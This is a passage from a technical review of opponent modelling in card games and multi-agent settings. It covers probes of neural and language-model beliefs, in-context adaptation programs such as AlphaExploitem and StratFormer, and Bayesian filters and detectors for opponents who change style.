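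Mohan recorded the activations and the opponent's true hand at every decision in 6,000 games, 2,000 against each of three opponents. Mohan then trained a single linear layer on 80% of the games to predict which of the 52 cards the opponent held, and tested it on the rest. For comparison, a card-counting baseline gave equal probability to every card not known to be elsewhere.

| Method | AUC | Top-13 recall |
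|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.500 | 24.9% |
| Card counting | 0.710 | 37.3% |
| Probe | 0.744 | 47.2% |

AUC is the probability that a method ranks a card the opponent holds above one they don't. Top-13 recall is the share of the opponent's hand found among the 13 cards the method ranks highest. The probe beat card counting by 3.4 points in AUC and 9.9 in recall, finding about 6.1 of the 13 cards compared with 4.8.

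The comparison doesn't establish Mohan's conclusion that the network holds more than public information alone can determine, because the baseline leaves out some of that information. When the opponent picks up a card from the open pile, both players know where it is until the opponent discards it. As Mohan describes it, the card-counting baseline gives such a card no extra weight, while the network receives a record of these cards as an input. Part of the gain could therefore come from memory rather than inference. A stricter baseline would treat picked-up cards as certainly held, or would train the same linear layer on the network's inputs.

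Even a comparison with a strict baseline would show only that a simple model can extract the information from the network's activations. The network might never use it. A researcher could test this by changing the activations so that the probe predicts a different hand, then checking whether the program discards different cards. Mohan did not run a test of this kind.

### Do language models use what they infer?

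Language models allow a third comparison, because researchers can also ask them for their prediction in words. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared the probe's prediction, the model's answer and the model's action. They call the probe's prediction an internal belief, and mean by this only information that a linear probe can extract. They studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three settings:

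- repeated matrix games with two actions, against an opponent with a fixed strategy;
- a larger Kuhn poker, with three players, 20 cards and three betting rounds;
- The Chameleon, a word game in which one player doesn't know the secret word.

The probes were more accurate than the models' answers for four of the five hidden quantities, including the opponent's card in poker. Sobotka and colleagues also trained a linear predictor on the raw information in the matrix games, a check missing from the rummy study. It predicted the opponent's type no better than chance, so the language model must have done some of the inference in that case.

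The internal beliefs became less reliable as play went on. Sobotka and colleagues compared each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule would give. The correlation between the two fell below half its initial value by the third turn in poker and by the tenth round in the matrix games, where Llama's later updates were also too small.

They then tested whether the beliefs affect the models' actions. They altered the activations to indicate a different opponent strategy or a higher opposing card, and checked whether the model's actions shifted toward those it took when this was really the case. In the matrix games, the actions shifted in the right direction in around 70% of trials, against 50% by chance. For gpt-oss 20B in poker, the result was about 50%. But a weak effect is hard to interpret, because the model may store the same information in another form that the intervention doesn't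 change.

Comparing payoffs avoids this difficulty. In 1,000 matrix games, Sobotka and colleagues calculated what each model would have earned by playing the best response to its internal belief. That response would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama's own play closed only 34.4% of the gap between random choice and the best possible result. The best response to its internal belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap.

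The 95% figure covers matrix games, not poker, and counts gains of any size. In those games the probe predicts the opponent's strategy, which is close to a simple count of past actions, and the linear predictor trained on raw information did nearly as well. An agent that counted the opponent's actions and chose the better reply would probably have beaten the models too. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the models waste information in the prompt, but weaker evidence that they form an accurate belief and then ignore it. The models' answers in words support the second claim better, because they don't depend on a probe and best responses to them also earned more than the models' own play.

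One cause of the poor play was a preference for the letter A. Llama often gave the better action a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but a much lower one when it was labelled B. Writing the internal belief into the prompt reduced this bias and changed the models' actions considerably, but it did not consistently raise their payoffs.

Sobotka and colleagues also tested three commercial models released between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering, were mostly free of the letter bias, and their stated beliefs were more accurate. The payoff comparison covered only GPT-5.4 mini, which answered directly. Acting on its own stated beliefs would have raised its payoff in 8.5% of trials with two actions and 28.1% of trials with three. The gap between its beliefs and actions had therefore nearly closed in the simplest games but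 was wider in slightly larger ones. These results don't establish how well the reasoning models, or stronger ones released since, turn their beliefs into actions.

### Checking every decision in poker

*Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) made a similar comparison in Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em and three other small games, using three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. At every decision, the researchers asked the model for an action and, in a separate request, how likely each of the opponent's possible hidden states was. They scored the model's stated probabilities against the correct ones for an equilibrium opponent.

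The error is the amount of probability that the model would have to move to match the correct answer. In the Kuhn hand above, the correct answer for an equilibrium opponent is 3/4 for the king and 1/4 for the jack, so a model that answers 1/2 for each has an error of 0.25. Across the five games, the models' average errors were between 0.250 and 0.288. This was better than uniform guessing, which would have had an error of about 0.35, but all three models did worse than a player who states the odds of the deal and never updates them.

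Kingston and colleagues then calculated how often the model's action was a best response to the belief it had just stated. A random action would often be a best response, so the table also gives the rate expected from random choice.

| Model | Kuhn | Leduc |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 0.46–0.48 |

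The actions of Qwen and Mistral are only weakly connected to their stated beliefs. In Kuhn poker, OLMo took the same action whatever card it held, so its beliefs could not have affected its play. Yet 83% of its actions were within 0.01 chips of the best available against equilibrium play, a higher share than for the other two models. Several choices in this game earn the same against an equilibrium opponent, so an action can score well without any inference.

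These results depend partly on how the prompts were worded. With an earlier wording, OLMo's action in Kuhn poker did vary with its cards at most decisions. The prompt asking for beliefs told the model to assume an opponent who could not be exploited, while the prompt asking for an action did not describe the opponent. This difference may explain some of the mismatch. Kingston and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to repeat the experiment with matching prompts.

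Other studies disagree about where the failure occurs. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), gpt-oss 20B moved around a grid, and in three example failures it correctly reported that a direction was blocked but chose it anyway. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), a study of Texas hold'em, the failure came earlier. The agents nearly always carried out the decision they stated, but that decision often didn't follow from their reasoning about the cards and the pot.

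Language models may also misjudge the opponent. *Readable Minds* (2026) describes poker agents that kept notes on their opponents' styles. Of 56 labels in these notes, 55.4% were right about the direction in which the opponent differed from normal play, which is not significantly better than chance. The agents' play shifted after they wrote a label, but the shift was not statistically significant either.

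Sobotka and colleagues suggest estimating the hidden state separately from choosing the action. The Skat program and Ataraxos already do this, since a fixed procedure calculates the move from the sampled states. Xia and colleagues' poker agent does the same with contexts that a language model predicts.

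## How do neural networks learn to recognise an opponent from past hands?

A single network can also learn both to infer what its opponent is like and to choose its actions. Researchers train it against many different opponents and reward it only for its winnings. The network receives the record of earlier hands against the current opponent, but not the opponent's identity. Its weights stay fixed after training, so it adapts to an opponent during a match only through the growing record of hands. Researchers call this in-context learning.

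Suppose half the training matches in Kuhn poker are against the nit and half against the maniac. If the record shows a bet with a jack, which only the maniac makes, the most profitable play is the best response to the maniac. If the record fits both types, the most profitable play is the best response to a mixture of the two, weighted by their posterior probabilities, with the training frequencies as the prior. This play earns the most in training whether or not the network calculates those probabilities.

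Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System*, consider games where everyone sees the state and each opponent follows one fixed policy from a known list. The network then has to remember only the state and a belief about which policy each opponent follows, because these summarise everything useful in the history. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) makes a similar argument about the memory of a trained network. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) tested the idea on recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. Once fully trained, these networks behaved almost exactly like agents that used Bayes' rule optimally.

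Zhu and Lin also point out that an agent plans badly if it treats its current belief as final, because it ignores what it could still learn. Training on the winnings of a whole match can avoid this in principle, because a call that loses slightly on average may be worthwhile if it reveals a card that improves play for the next fifty hands.

Keeping the belief separate from the policy may also help. Shen (2019), in *Robust Opponent Modeling via Adversarial Ensemble Reinforcement Learning in Asymmetric Imperfect-Information Games*, conjectured that a single recurrent network struggles to learn both how to summarise the history and how to respond to it. Rewards are also noisy, because the same action can win against one hidden type and lose against another. In Shen's experiments, a policy that received an explicit belief outperformed a recurrent network. However, that belief depended on a learned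 model of the opponent, so errors in the model would carry over into the belief.

### Why the range of training opponents matters

A network that always meets the same opponent can learn one good response and ignore the history. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents against randomly generated fixed strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. The agents quickly adapted to whichever strategy they met, without a label identifying it.

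In the main experiment, agents played half their matches against these fixed strategies and half against other learning agents, and they learned to cooperate. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, or told the agents whom they faced, the agents learned to defect. The researchers conclude that agents develop in-context inference when they have to identify varied opponents. The evidence from these two changes is indirect, because the researchers measured cooperation rather than inference.

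Training against more opponents also takes more computation. Shen therefore trained a separate opponent to beat the agent, used its score to measure the agent's weakness, and searched for the set of training opponents that best balanced robustness against computation. The resulting agent was more robust for the same amount of computation.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games*, generated two kinds of poker opponent. Some played with random action probabilities at every information set. Others used intermediate strategies from algorithms that gradually approach equilibrium, so they ranged from naive to strong. The researchers ran a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm against each opponent and recorded how the algorithm's play improved. They then trained a transformer, a network that weighs the items in a sequence against one another, to predict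 the next action in these records, so it learned to imitate the process of improvement.

In Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and the card game Goofspiel, it won more than equilibrium play against new random opponents after a limited number of interactions. A longer record made little difference in Kuhn poker but helped in three-player Goofspiel. Murgoci and colleagues object that it is unclear whether the training and tests include enough of the flawed but sensible strategies that people use.

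### How AlphaExploitem uses past hands

Murgoci and colleagues introduced AlphaExploitem in May 2026. It extends AlphaHoldem, a 2022 poker program that learned by playing earlier versions of itself and used information only from the current hand. AlphaExploitem has three separate input streams: the cards the player can see, the betting in the current hand, and a record of completed hands against the same opponent.

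Earlier recurrent networks for poker, such as those in Li (2018), *Opponent Modeling and Exploitation in Poker Using Evolved Recurrent Neural Networks*, relied on statistics calculated in advance. AlphaExploitem instead receives each past event as a token, which can represent one of the player's own actions, an opponent's action, a private card, a public card or a card the opponent revealed. The record omits winnings because they can be calculated from the actions and cards.

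Two transformers process this record. The within-hand transformer condenses the tokens from one past hand into a single vector, or list of numbers. The across-hand transformer then combines the vectors for all past hands into one vector for the session, which can serve as the network's belief about the opponent. A further network takes this vector and the other two streams and outputs the probability of each action and an estimate of future winnings, which is used in training.

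The program trains against three pools of opponents:

- The league contains its strongest earlier versions. A new version replaces the lowest-rated member if its own rating is higher. This teaches sound play.
- The hand-written pool contains fixed weak players, seven in Kuhn poker and eight in Leduc. They include the nit, the maniac and the calling station.
- The buffer contains other earlier versions, 25 of them in Leduc. These may have flaws that nobody thought to write into the second pool, and they also adapt to past hands.

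### What the history is worth

Murgoci and colleagues tested the program against the hand-written opponents from training and against new ones, seven in Kuhn poker and twelve in Leduc. They then repeated the test with the history blanked out. The table gives winnings in chips per hand, with one chip counted as one big blind. The best-response column averages the values Murgoci and colleagues calculated for each opponent. The equilibrium figures for Kuhn poker are for α = 0.1.

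| Game and opponents | History blanked | Equilibrium play | With history | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, familiar | 0.54 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 0.52 | 0.53 | 1.16 | 1.92 |
| Kuhn, familiar | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

With the history, the program wins about twice as much in Leduc and three to four times as much in Kuhn poker as it does without it. Murgoci and colleagues conclude that it exploits new opponents as well as it exploits familiar ones. In Leduc it does win as many chips from new opponents, but they are weaker, so there is more to win. The program closed about 62% of the gap between equilibrium play and the best response against familiar Leduc opponents, and 45% against new ones. In Kuhn poker the figures are 92% and 38%. Some of what the network learned therefore carries over to new opponents, but much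 of it is specific to those it trained against.

One of the new Kuhn opponents switches every 50 hands between playing like the maniac and folding everything. Its listed best-response value, 0.333, is the most a player can win against the average of the two styles. A player who always knew the current style would win 0.625, so the maximum possible winnings against this pool are slightly higher than the table shows.

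Blanking the history is an imperfect test because the network saw an empty record in training only at the start of a match, and never learned to play a whole match without one. The blanked program may therefore play worse than a network trained without history, and the difference between the full and blanked programs would then exaggerate what the history contributes. Murgoci and colleagues, however, call this difference a lower bound on that contribution. One of their reasons is that the blanked program wins clearly more than equilibrium play against both Leduc pools, but their figures for the new opponents are close, at 0.52 and 0.535.

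A fairer comparison is with a network that has no history stream but trains against the same three pools. Murgoci and colleagues trained such a network, and AlphaExploitem did better than it against every hand-written opponent. The history therefore probably helps, though the size of the benefit is less certain than it appears from the table.

Neither comparison shows what the network infers, which could be the opponent's style or only how often the opponent folds. A more direct test would give the network a nit's record while it plays against a maniac, and check whether it switches to the strategy that counters a nit.

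Against an equilibrium opponent in Leduc, AlphaExploitem lost only slightly. This is limited evidence of safety, because the Kuhn counter to the nit breaks even against equilibrium play over both seats but loses heavily to the maniac. Measuring safety would require computing AlphaExploitem's exploitability.

### StratFormer's two phases

In *StratFormer*, published a month earlier, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained a transformer with more explicit guidance. The model first learns to predict an opponent's actions, then learns to exploit that opponent.

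In the first phase, the agent plays an equilibrium policy with occasional random actions, while one output of the network learns to predict what the opponent will do. In the second phase, the agent uses its own policy, and another output learns to choose actions. Its training target is a mixture of equilibrium play and the best response to the current opponent. The weight on equilibrium play depends on the opponent's exploitability ε:

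λ(ε) = 0.35 × max(0, 1 − ε/0.40)

If ε is 0.40 or more, the weight is zero and the network learns only the best response. For an equilibrium opponent, the weight is 0.35. Prediction training continues throughout this phase.

StratFormer's network receives 25 numbers at every decision, including the decisions its opponent makes. Nine describe the cards, the pot and recent actions, and one marks whose turn it is. The other fifteen are running rates of folding, calling and raising in five situations: overall, in the first round, in the second round, when facing a raise and when not facing one. AlphaExploitem is not given such statistics and has to learn to compute them.

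Caen and colleagues made their opponents by distorting an equilibrium policy for Leduc. They changed the probabilities only where equilibrium mixes several actions, so an equilibrium policy gains nothing from these opponents' mistakes, as with the Kuhn nit and maniac. StratFormer trained against 50 such opponents and then faced 12 new ones. The table shows some of the results in big blinds per hand. The gain is StratFormer's winnings minus those of equilibrium play on the same deals.

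| Opponent | Exploitability | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Strong maniac | 1.26 | +0.821 |
| Strong loose-aggressive player | 0.60 | +0.193 |
| Strong over-caller | 0.53 | +0.013 |
| Mild passive player | 0.15 | −0.058 |
| Mild over-caller | 0.23 | −0.171 |
| Average of all twelve | 0.46 | +0.106 |
| Equilibrium player | 0 | −0.050 |

The average depends heavily on the strong maniac, and falls to 0.041 without it. Best responses would have won 0.46 on average, and StratFormer won less than a quarter of that. It also lost money to the mild over-caller. Caen and colleagues suggest that it bluffed too often against a player who rarely folds, and conclude that an accurate model of the opponent isn't enough unless the policy also responds to it correctly.

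Caen and colleagues also trained versions of StratFormer without some of its features. A version without separate phases, trained only towards the best response, gained almost as much on average (0.102) but lost twice as much to equilibrium play. Reducing the weight on predicting the opponent in the second phase lowered the average gain to 0.061 and raised the loss to equilibrium play to 0.283. These versions had a shorter test than the full one, so small differences mean little. They did not test StratFormer with its history blanked, so some of its gain could come from a fixed style that does well on average against these opponents.

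Many of AlphaExploitem's opponents are much easier to profit from because they make outright blunders, such as folding strong hands. StratFormer's figures therefore do not show that AlphaExploitem is the better program.

### Using the prediction to search

AlphaExploitem and StratFormer choose an action directly from the network's output. OMIS, which Jing, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Opponent Modeling with In-context Search*, also looks ahead before it acts. Jing and colleagues first trained a best response to each of ten opponents. They then recorded games between the opponents and these best responses, and trained a transformer on the records to produce three outputs:

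- an actor, which predicts the best response's next action;
- an imitator, which predicts the opponent's next action;
- a critic, which estimates the agent's future return.

All three outputs depend on a record of the opponent's recent behaviour. At each decision, OMIS tries every legal action in simulation. It continues for L more steps, using the actor for its own moves and the imitator for the opponent's, and the critic estimates the value of the final position. Over M simulations, the estimated value of action a is

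Q(a) = (1/M) × Σ [r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴸr_L + γᴸ⁺¹V]

where r is the reward at each step, V is the critic's estimate, and γ is a discount that gives later rewards less weight. OMIS takes the action with the highest value if that value passes a threshold, and otherwise follows the actor. Jing and colleagues added the threshold because search alone did not always help.

They tested OMIS on a chase game, a foraging game and a cooking game, with opponents who changed policy every few episodes. Search raised the average return in all three. Against new opponents, the imitator's predictions were right only 46% of the time in the chase game, 56% in foraging and 64% in cooking.

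Jing and colleagues also prove that, under idealised assumptions, the network without search treats an unfamiliar opponent as the most similar one from training. It therefore has the same problem as a Bayesian player whose list of opponent types omits the real one. Their proof that search improves the policy has a related limitation, because it guarantees an improvement only against the opponent the network predicts, who may not be the real one.

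Weis and colleagues also simulate the future with a network that predicts both players, and then retrain it on the improved play. *CooT* (2025) predicts best responses in context, like OMIS without its search, to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. None of these methods yet offers search for poker. In OMIS's test games every player sees the whole state, but a search in poker would also have to simulate the opponent's possible cards. Ataraxos simulates the opponent's hidden pieces in Stratego, but with a fixed model of its own play. Jing and colleagues describe extending OMIS to imperfect information as an open problem.

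### Small games and unchanging opponents

Almost all the poker opponents in these tests follow a fixed policy that researchers wrote or generated. But people change how they play, and some would try to mislead an agent that adapts. To show how this can happen, Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to adapt and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to steer the first into cooperating on unfair terms and took the larger share of the reward.

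The methods also rely on small games. Caen and colleagues calculate exact best responses as training targets, which isn't feasible in Texas hold'em. Murgoci and colleagues expect it would be harder to write a varied set of weak opponents there, and their program can hold only a limited number of past hands. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) is more recent work on representing policies in such games.

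Language models can already take long histories as input in the full-sized game. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten models played heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, with 20,000 hands for each pair. Matches lasted 100 hands, and each model received the complete record of its match so far. The models were instructed to play close to equilibrium and deviate only to exploit the opponent. Both players' cards were revealed after every hand, even after a fold, which removes much of the difficulty of learning from hands in which the opponent's cards stay hidden.

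GPT-5.2 won the most, at 46.6 BB/100, while GPT-5 mini lost 94.9, more than the 75 it would have lost by folding every hand. Differences this large probably reflect basic skill at least as much as adaptation. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compare the models with one another, not with the same models without their history, so the win rates do not measure how much any of them gained from recognising its opponent.

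## How is context tracked at a full table or when a player changes style?

At a table of six, a player faces five opponents. If each has one of four styles, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 ways to assign styles to seats, or 56 if only the number of players with each style matters. Players can also leave, join or change style during a session.

Keeping a separate belief about each opponent takes only four probabilities per opponent, or twenty numbers in all, but preparing a policy for each of the 1,024 seatings takes a lot of computation. Separate beliefs also miss any connection between the opponents. If two players both tend to loosen up after a big pot, seeing one do so is evidence about the other. Albrecht and Stone distinguish between methods that assume other agents choose independently and methods that allow their choices to be correlated.

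### One label for the whole table

A table-level label, such as "mostly passive" or "everyone is adapting to the last big bluff", replaces the five separate labels. The agent needs only one policy per label, and all five opponents' actions count as evidence for the same label. The label can also represent changes that affect several players at once.

A single label for the whole table doesn't identify which player has which style. Suppose one opponent is left in a hand, and a pot-sized bluff wins if that opponent folds. A nit folds 80% of the time and a calling station 20%. If the label gives only the mix at the table, half nits and half calling stations, the bluff breaks even on average. A player who knows which type is still in the hand bluffs only the nit, and gains an average of 0.6 of the pot per bluff.

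Xia and colleagues tested their agent, which uses a table-level context, against five mixtures of opponents in six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Some opponents were programs trained with either PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, or CFR, a method for approximating equilibrium. Others were language models, either general-purpose or trained only to imitate expert play.

| Five opponents | Winnings, BB/100 |
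|---|---|
| 5 PPO | +18.6 |
| 3 PPO, 2 imitators | +16.2 |
| 1 GPT-4o, 2 PPO, 2 imitators | +14.1 |
| 2 CFR, 3 PPO | +12.4 |
| 5 copies of the agent | +1.5 |

Six copies of the same agent must average zero, so the last row suggests an error of at least 1.5 BB/100, and some of the differences between the other rows may also be noise. The agent beat every mixture of other programs, but a good fixed style might have done so too, without recognising the opponents. Xia and colleagues do not list the context labels they used in poker or report how often the agent predicted the right one against each mixture.

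### Modelling every opponent at once

The alternative is to model each opponent individually. The beliefs about them must still be updated together because the hidden cards come from the same deck. Three-player Kuhn poker, for example, has four cards: a jack, queen, king and ace. If the first player bets with the ace and both opponents fold, at most one of them can have folded the king. The likelihood is therefore a sum over the possible pairs of hidden cards, and it doesn't separate into one factor for each opponent.

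*Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick, 2022) describes an agent for this game. Before play, the agent samples ten strategies for each opponent in each of the three seats, from a distribution centred on an equilibrium strategy. During play, it assigns a probability to every combination of samples (100 combinations with two opponents) and updates these probabilities after each hand with Bayes' rule. This is a form of importance sampling, which draws samples from a convenient distribution and weights them to represent another. The agent plays an equilibrium strategy for the first 100 hands and then the best response to its model.

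The agent played matches of 3,000 hands against ten programs that students had written for a class and three exact equilibrium strategies. It finished first, winning 48 thousandths of a chip per hand. The equilibrium strategies won 37, 35 and 30 thousandths, and the students' programs ranged from −172 to 34. The standard errors were at most 0.6, so luck with the cards doesn't explain the lead, but a different pool of opponents could have produced a different ranking.

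The agent's win depended on its prior. When Ganzfried and colleagues centred the samples on random play instead of equilibrium, the agent fell to −54 and finished second to last. Ten samples of near-random play are unlikely to include anything like a competent opponent. More samples improved the results, but the computation grows quickly, since five opponents with ten samples each would require 100,000 combinations.

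The agent also discards some of what it learns from the joint update, because it averages the result into one strategy per opponent before choosing its response. Averaging is exact against a single opponent, but with two, the payoff depends on the product of their action probabilities. The average of that product equals the product of the averages only if the agent's beliefs about the two opponents are uncorrelated.

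Equilibrium is also a weaker fallback at a full table, because its guaranteed minimum payoff holds only in two-player zero-sum games. With more players, a player who sticks to equilibrium can do worse when others deviate from it.

Recent estimation methods still mostly assume one opponent. *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Nguyen, Seo and Wang, 2026) models a single opponent with a fixed strategy. Extending such a method to a full table would be harder because, with several unknown opponents, the likelihood involves products of their strategies and may no longer be concave. A search could then stop at a local optimum.

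### A filter for changing styles

Ordinary Bayesian updating becomes too confident if the opponent can change style. Suppose an opponent raises with probability 0.2 under style A and 0.8 under style B. Each raise multiplies the odds on B by four, and each non-raise divides them by four. After a spell of style A with 20 more non-raises than raises, the odds on A have grown by a factor of about a trillion. If the opponent then switches to B, it takes 20 more raises than non-raises to return the odds to their starting value.

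A hidden Markov model allows for the change. It assumes that the style is hidden and that the chance of the next style depends only on the current one. If the opponent switches with probability ρ before each action, the player updates the belief in two steps:

- Spread: P⁻(B) = (1 − ρ) × P(B) + ρ × P(A)
- Multiply: P(B | action) = P⁻(B) × L(action | B) ÷ [P⁻(A) × L(action | A) + P⁻(B) × L(action | B)]

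Here P⁻(A) = 1 − P⁻(B). Suppose ρ is 2% and the player is 99% sure of style A. Spreading raises the probability of B from 0.01 to 0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0296. If the opponent then raises, the probability of B becomes (0.0296 × 0.8) ÷ (0.0296 × 0.8 + 0.9704 × 0.2) = 0.11. A second raise takes it to 0.36 and a third to 0.70. The table compares this result with those for other assumed rates, starting from the same belief.

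| Assumed switching rate | After one raise | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| 2% | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.88 |

At an assumed rate of 10%, two raises in a row, instead of three, are enough to make B the more likely style. But an opponent who keeps to style A also raises sometimes, and on average takes only 30 actions to produce two raises in a row, compared with 155 to produce three. A higher assumed rate therefore detects real changes sooner but causes more false alarms.

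The spreading step also limits how certain the player can become. With a rate of 2%, the probability of B never stays below about 0.7%, however long the opponent plays like A. With a rate of 10%, the limit is about 3.6%.

The mix of playing styles at a full table changes more often than any one opponent's style. If each of five opponents independently has a 2% chance of switching style before a hand, at least one of them switches before 9.6% of hands. A belief about the exact mix has to allow for changes at this rate, while a broader label for the table can stay the same when only one player switches.

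### Testing the filter in Kuhn poker

Bard and Bowling (2007), in *Particle Filtering for Dynamic Agent Modelling in Simplified Poker*, applied this idea to the second player in Kuhn poker, tracking how often that player bluffs with the jack and calls with the queen. Their particle filter represents the belief about the player's strategy as a set of sampled strategies. After each hand, it moves the samples according to the assumed pattern of change, then redraws them in proportion to how likely each strategy was to produce the observed play. The moves let the samples reach strategies that were not in the original set.

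Some opponents switched to a random new strategy with a fixed probability after each hand, and others changed gradually. Equilibrium play would have lost about 55 chips per 1,000 hands from this seat, and the best fixed response to opponents of this kind would have broken even. A filter given the correct pattern and rate of change made a profit against all nine opponents.

A filter that assumed a fixed strategy lost almost 22 chips per 1,000 hands against an opponent who switched after 5% of hands. Of the fixed switching rates that Bard and Bowling tried, 1% gave the best average result against the switching opponents. A filter that learned the rate during play did better against most of them and never significantly worse. Mistaking switching for drift, or the reverse, cost this filter at most 9 chips per 1,000 hands.

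An opponent may also choose a style afresh for every hand. With two equally likely styles, this is the same as ρ = 1/2, and the style used in one hand gives no information about the next. The player should instead estimate the proportion of hands played in each style. Nguyen and colleagues do this by calculating how likely each style is to have produced each hand, averaging these probabilities over all hands to update the proportions, and repeating. In Leduc poker, after at most 110 hands, their method had less than 1% of the regret of a player who assumed random play, provided that a mixture of the listed styles could reproduce the opponent's strategy. Against other opponents, the methods that relied on a list did no better than assuming random play.

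### Detecting a change

Policy-reuse methods keep a library of policies and choose one according to the opponent's inferred type. Several can also detect when that type has changed. The simplest way is to keep every type's probability above zero. The BPR+ algorithm in *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) does this by adding a small constant to the beliefs. This has much the same effect as the spreading step, but it doesn't model how often the opponent switches.

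A player can also miss a change in an opponent's style because the player's current policy never reveals it. For example, a player who counters the Kuhn maniac by always passing would not notice if the maniac kept bluffing with every jack but started folding queens to a bet. Betting with the jack would then earn an extra 1/6 of a chip per hand. BPR+ deals with this problem by continuing to explore even after it has found a good response. But if the maniac has not changed, a bluff made to test it loses an extra chip on average.

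BPR+ also checks for opponent types missing from its list. If the rewards over the last n rounds are improbable under every known type, it starts learning a new one. A larger n reduces false alarms but delays detection. The algorithm assumes that the opponent won't switch again during learning.

Rewards alone can be poor evidence of which policy another agent is using. In *A Deep Bayesian Policy Reuse Approach Against Non-Stationary Agents*, Zheng, Meng and colleagues give the example of a cooperative game in which every mismatch between partners gives a reward of zero. From a zero, the agent can infer that its response was wrong, but not which response would be right. They therefore combine the rewards with a model of the other agent's actions. Their algorithm changes policy only between episodes, so if the opponent switches early in an episode, the agent uses the wrong response until that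 episode ends.

A method that checks every action can respond sooner. Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, keep a running error for each known policy. An action that the policy would take with probability p adds 1 − p to its error. After each action, the method subtracts

α × Σ p(1 − p) + (1 − α) × (n − 1)/n

where the sum runs over the n possible actions. The first part is the average error if the opponent follows the policy, and the second is the average if the opponent acts at random. The error can't fall below zero. When the error of the assumed policy reaches a threshold, the agent switches to the policy with the lowest error.

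The setting α controls how strict the test is. For the two styles above, the average change in style A's error per action, before it reaches either limit, is:

| α | Opponent still uses A | Opponent has switched to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −0.036 | +0.324 |
| 0.99 | −0.002 | +0.358 |

The stricter setting reaches the threshold slightly sooner after a real switch. But while the opponent keeps playing style A, the error barely falls on average, so a few unusual actions can more easily push it over the threshold.

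Mridul and colleagues tested the method in a game where two predators chase two prey, and one predator changes its target every 100 steps. The other predator earned 90.0 per episode with the detector and 60.1 with a single trained policy. That policy received only the current state, not its partner's past actions, so the comparison shows that tracking the partner helps, but not that this detector is better than a Bayesian filter. The game also has no hidden cards. In poker, a detector would have to average the probability of an observed action over the cards the opponent might hold.

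How much a player loses by noticing a change late depends on how long each style lasts. Suppose a Kuhn opponent alternates between nit and maniac every 50 hands, and the player needs d hands to notice each change. The right counter-strategy wins 1/4 of a chip a hand, and the wrong one loses 1/4 on average over the two directions of change. The player wins an average of (50 − 2d)/200 chips a hand, so a ten-hand delay reduces winnings from 0.25 to 0.15 chips a hand. If the delay is more than 25 hands, the player would do better with equilibrium play, which breaks even against both styles.

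*Efficiently detecting switches against non-stationary opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) proves that its method detects an opponent's switches with high probability. DiGiovanni (2021) gives a regret bound for games against a player who switches policies.

### Schedules and reactions

If an opponent changes style every 50 hands whatever happens, a player who learns the schedule can avoid the delay, even if the changes are large. The player sets ρ close to zero during each spell and close to one at the end of it.

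If an opponent reacts to the player, the player's own actions affect the chance that the opponent changes style. Suppose a nit usually becomes a calling station with probability 2%, but with probability 50% after seeing the player show a bluff. After showing a bluff, the player should expect more calls even before seeing one. The value of the bluff also has to include its effect on later hands. Bard and Bowling's agent ignores this effect because it maximises winnings only in the current hand. Bard and Bowling acknowledge that strong human players pay attention to recent play and do not change style at random.

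An opponent's reactions also make it harder to define a mistake. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. If a player cooperates with it for 100 rounds, it cooperates for all 100. Defecting every time would have scored higher against that fixed record, but tit-for-tat would have responded by defecting from the second round onwards. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, note that this makes the standard definition of regret inadequate against adaptive opponents.

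Tit-for-tat also never changes its strategy, although its actions change. A detector whose only types are "always cooperates" and "always defects" would report repeated switches between them. If its types also described how a player responds to the previous round, the detector could recognise a single fixed rule.

The hardest opponents to track are those who also model the player. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018) presents an algorithm for playing against opponents who switch strategies or who themselves rely on policy reuse. The algorithm works only with two players, so it does not cover a full table, where several opponents react to the player and to one another.

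## How are specialised policies built so that a wrong guess is not ruinous?

Once an agent has identified an opponent's type, it needs a policy to use against that type. A best response earns the most if the identification is right, but it can lose heavily to everyone else. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured these losses in heads-up Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes.

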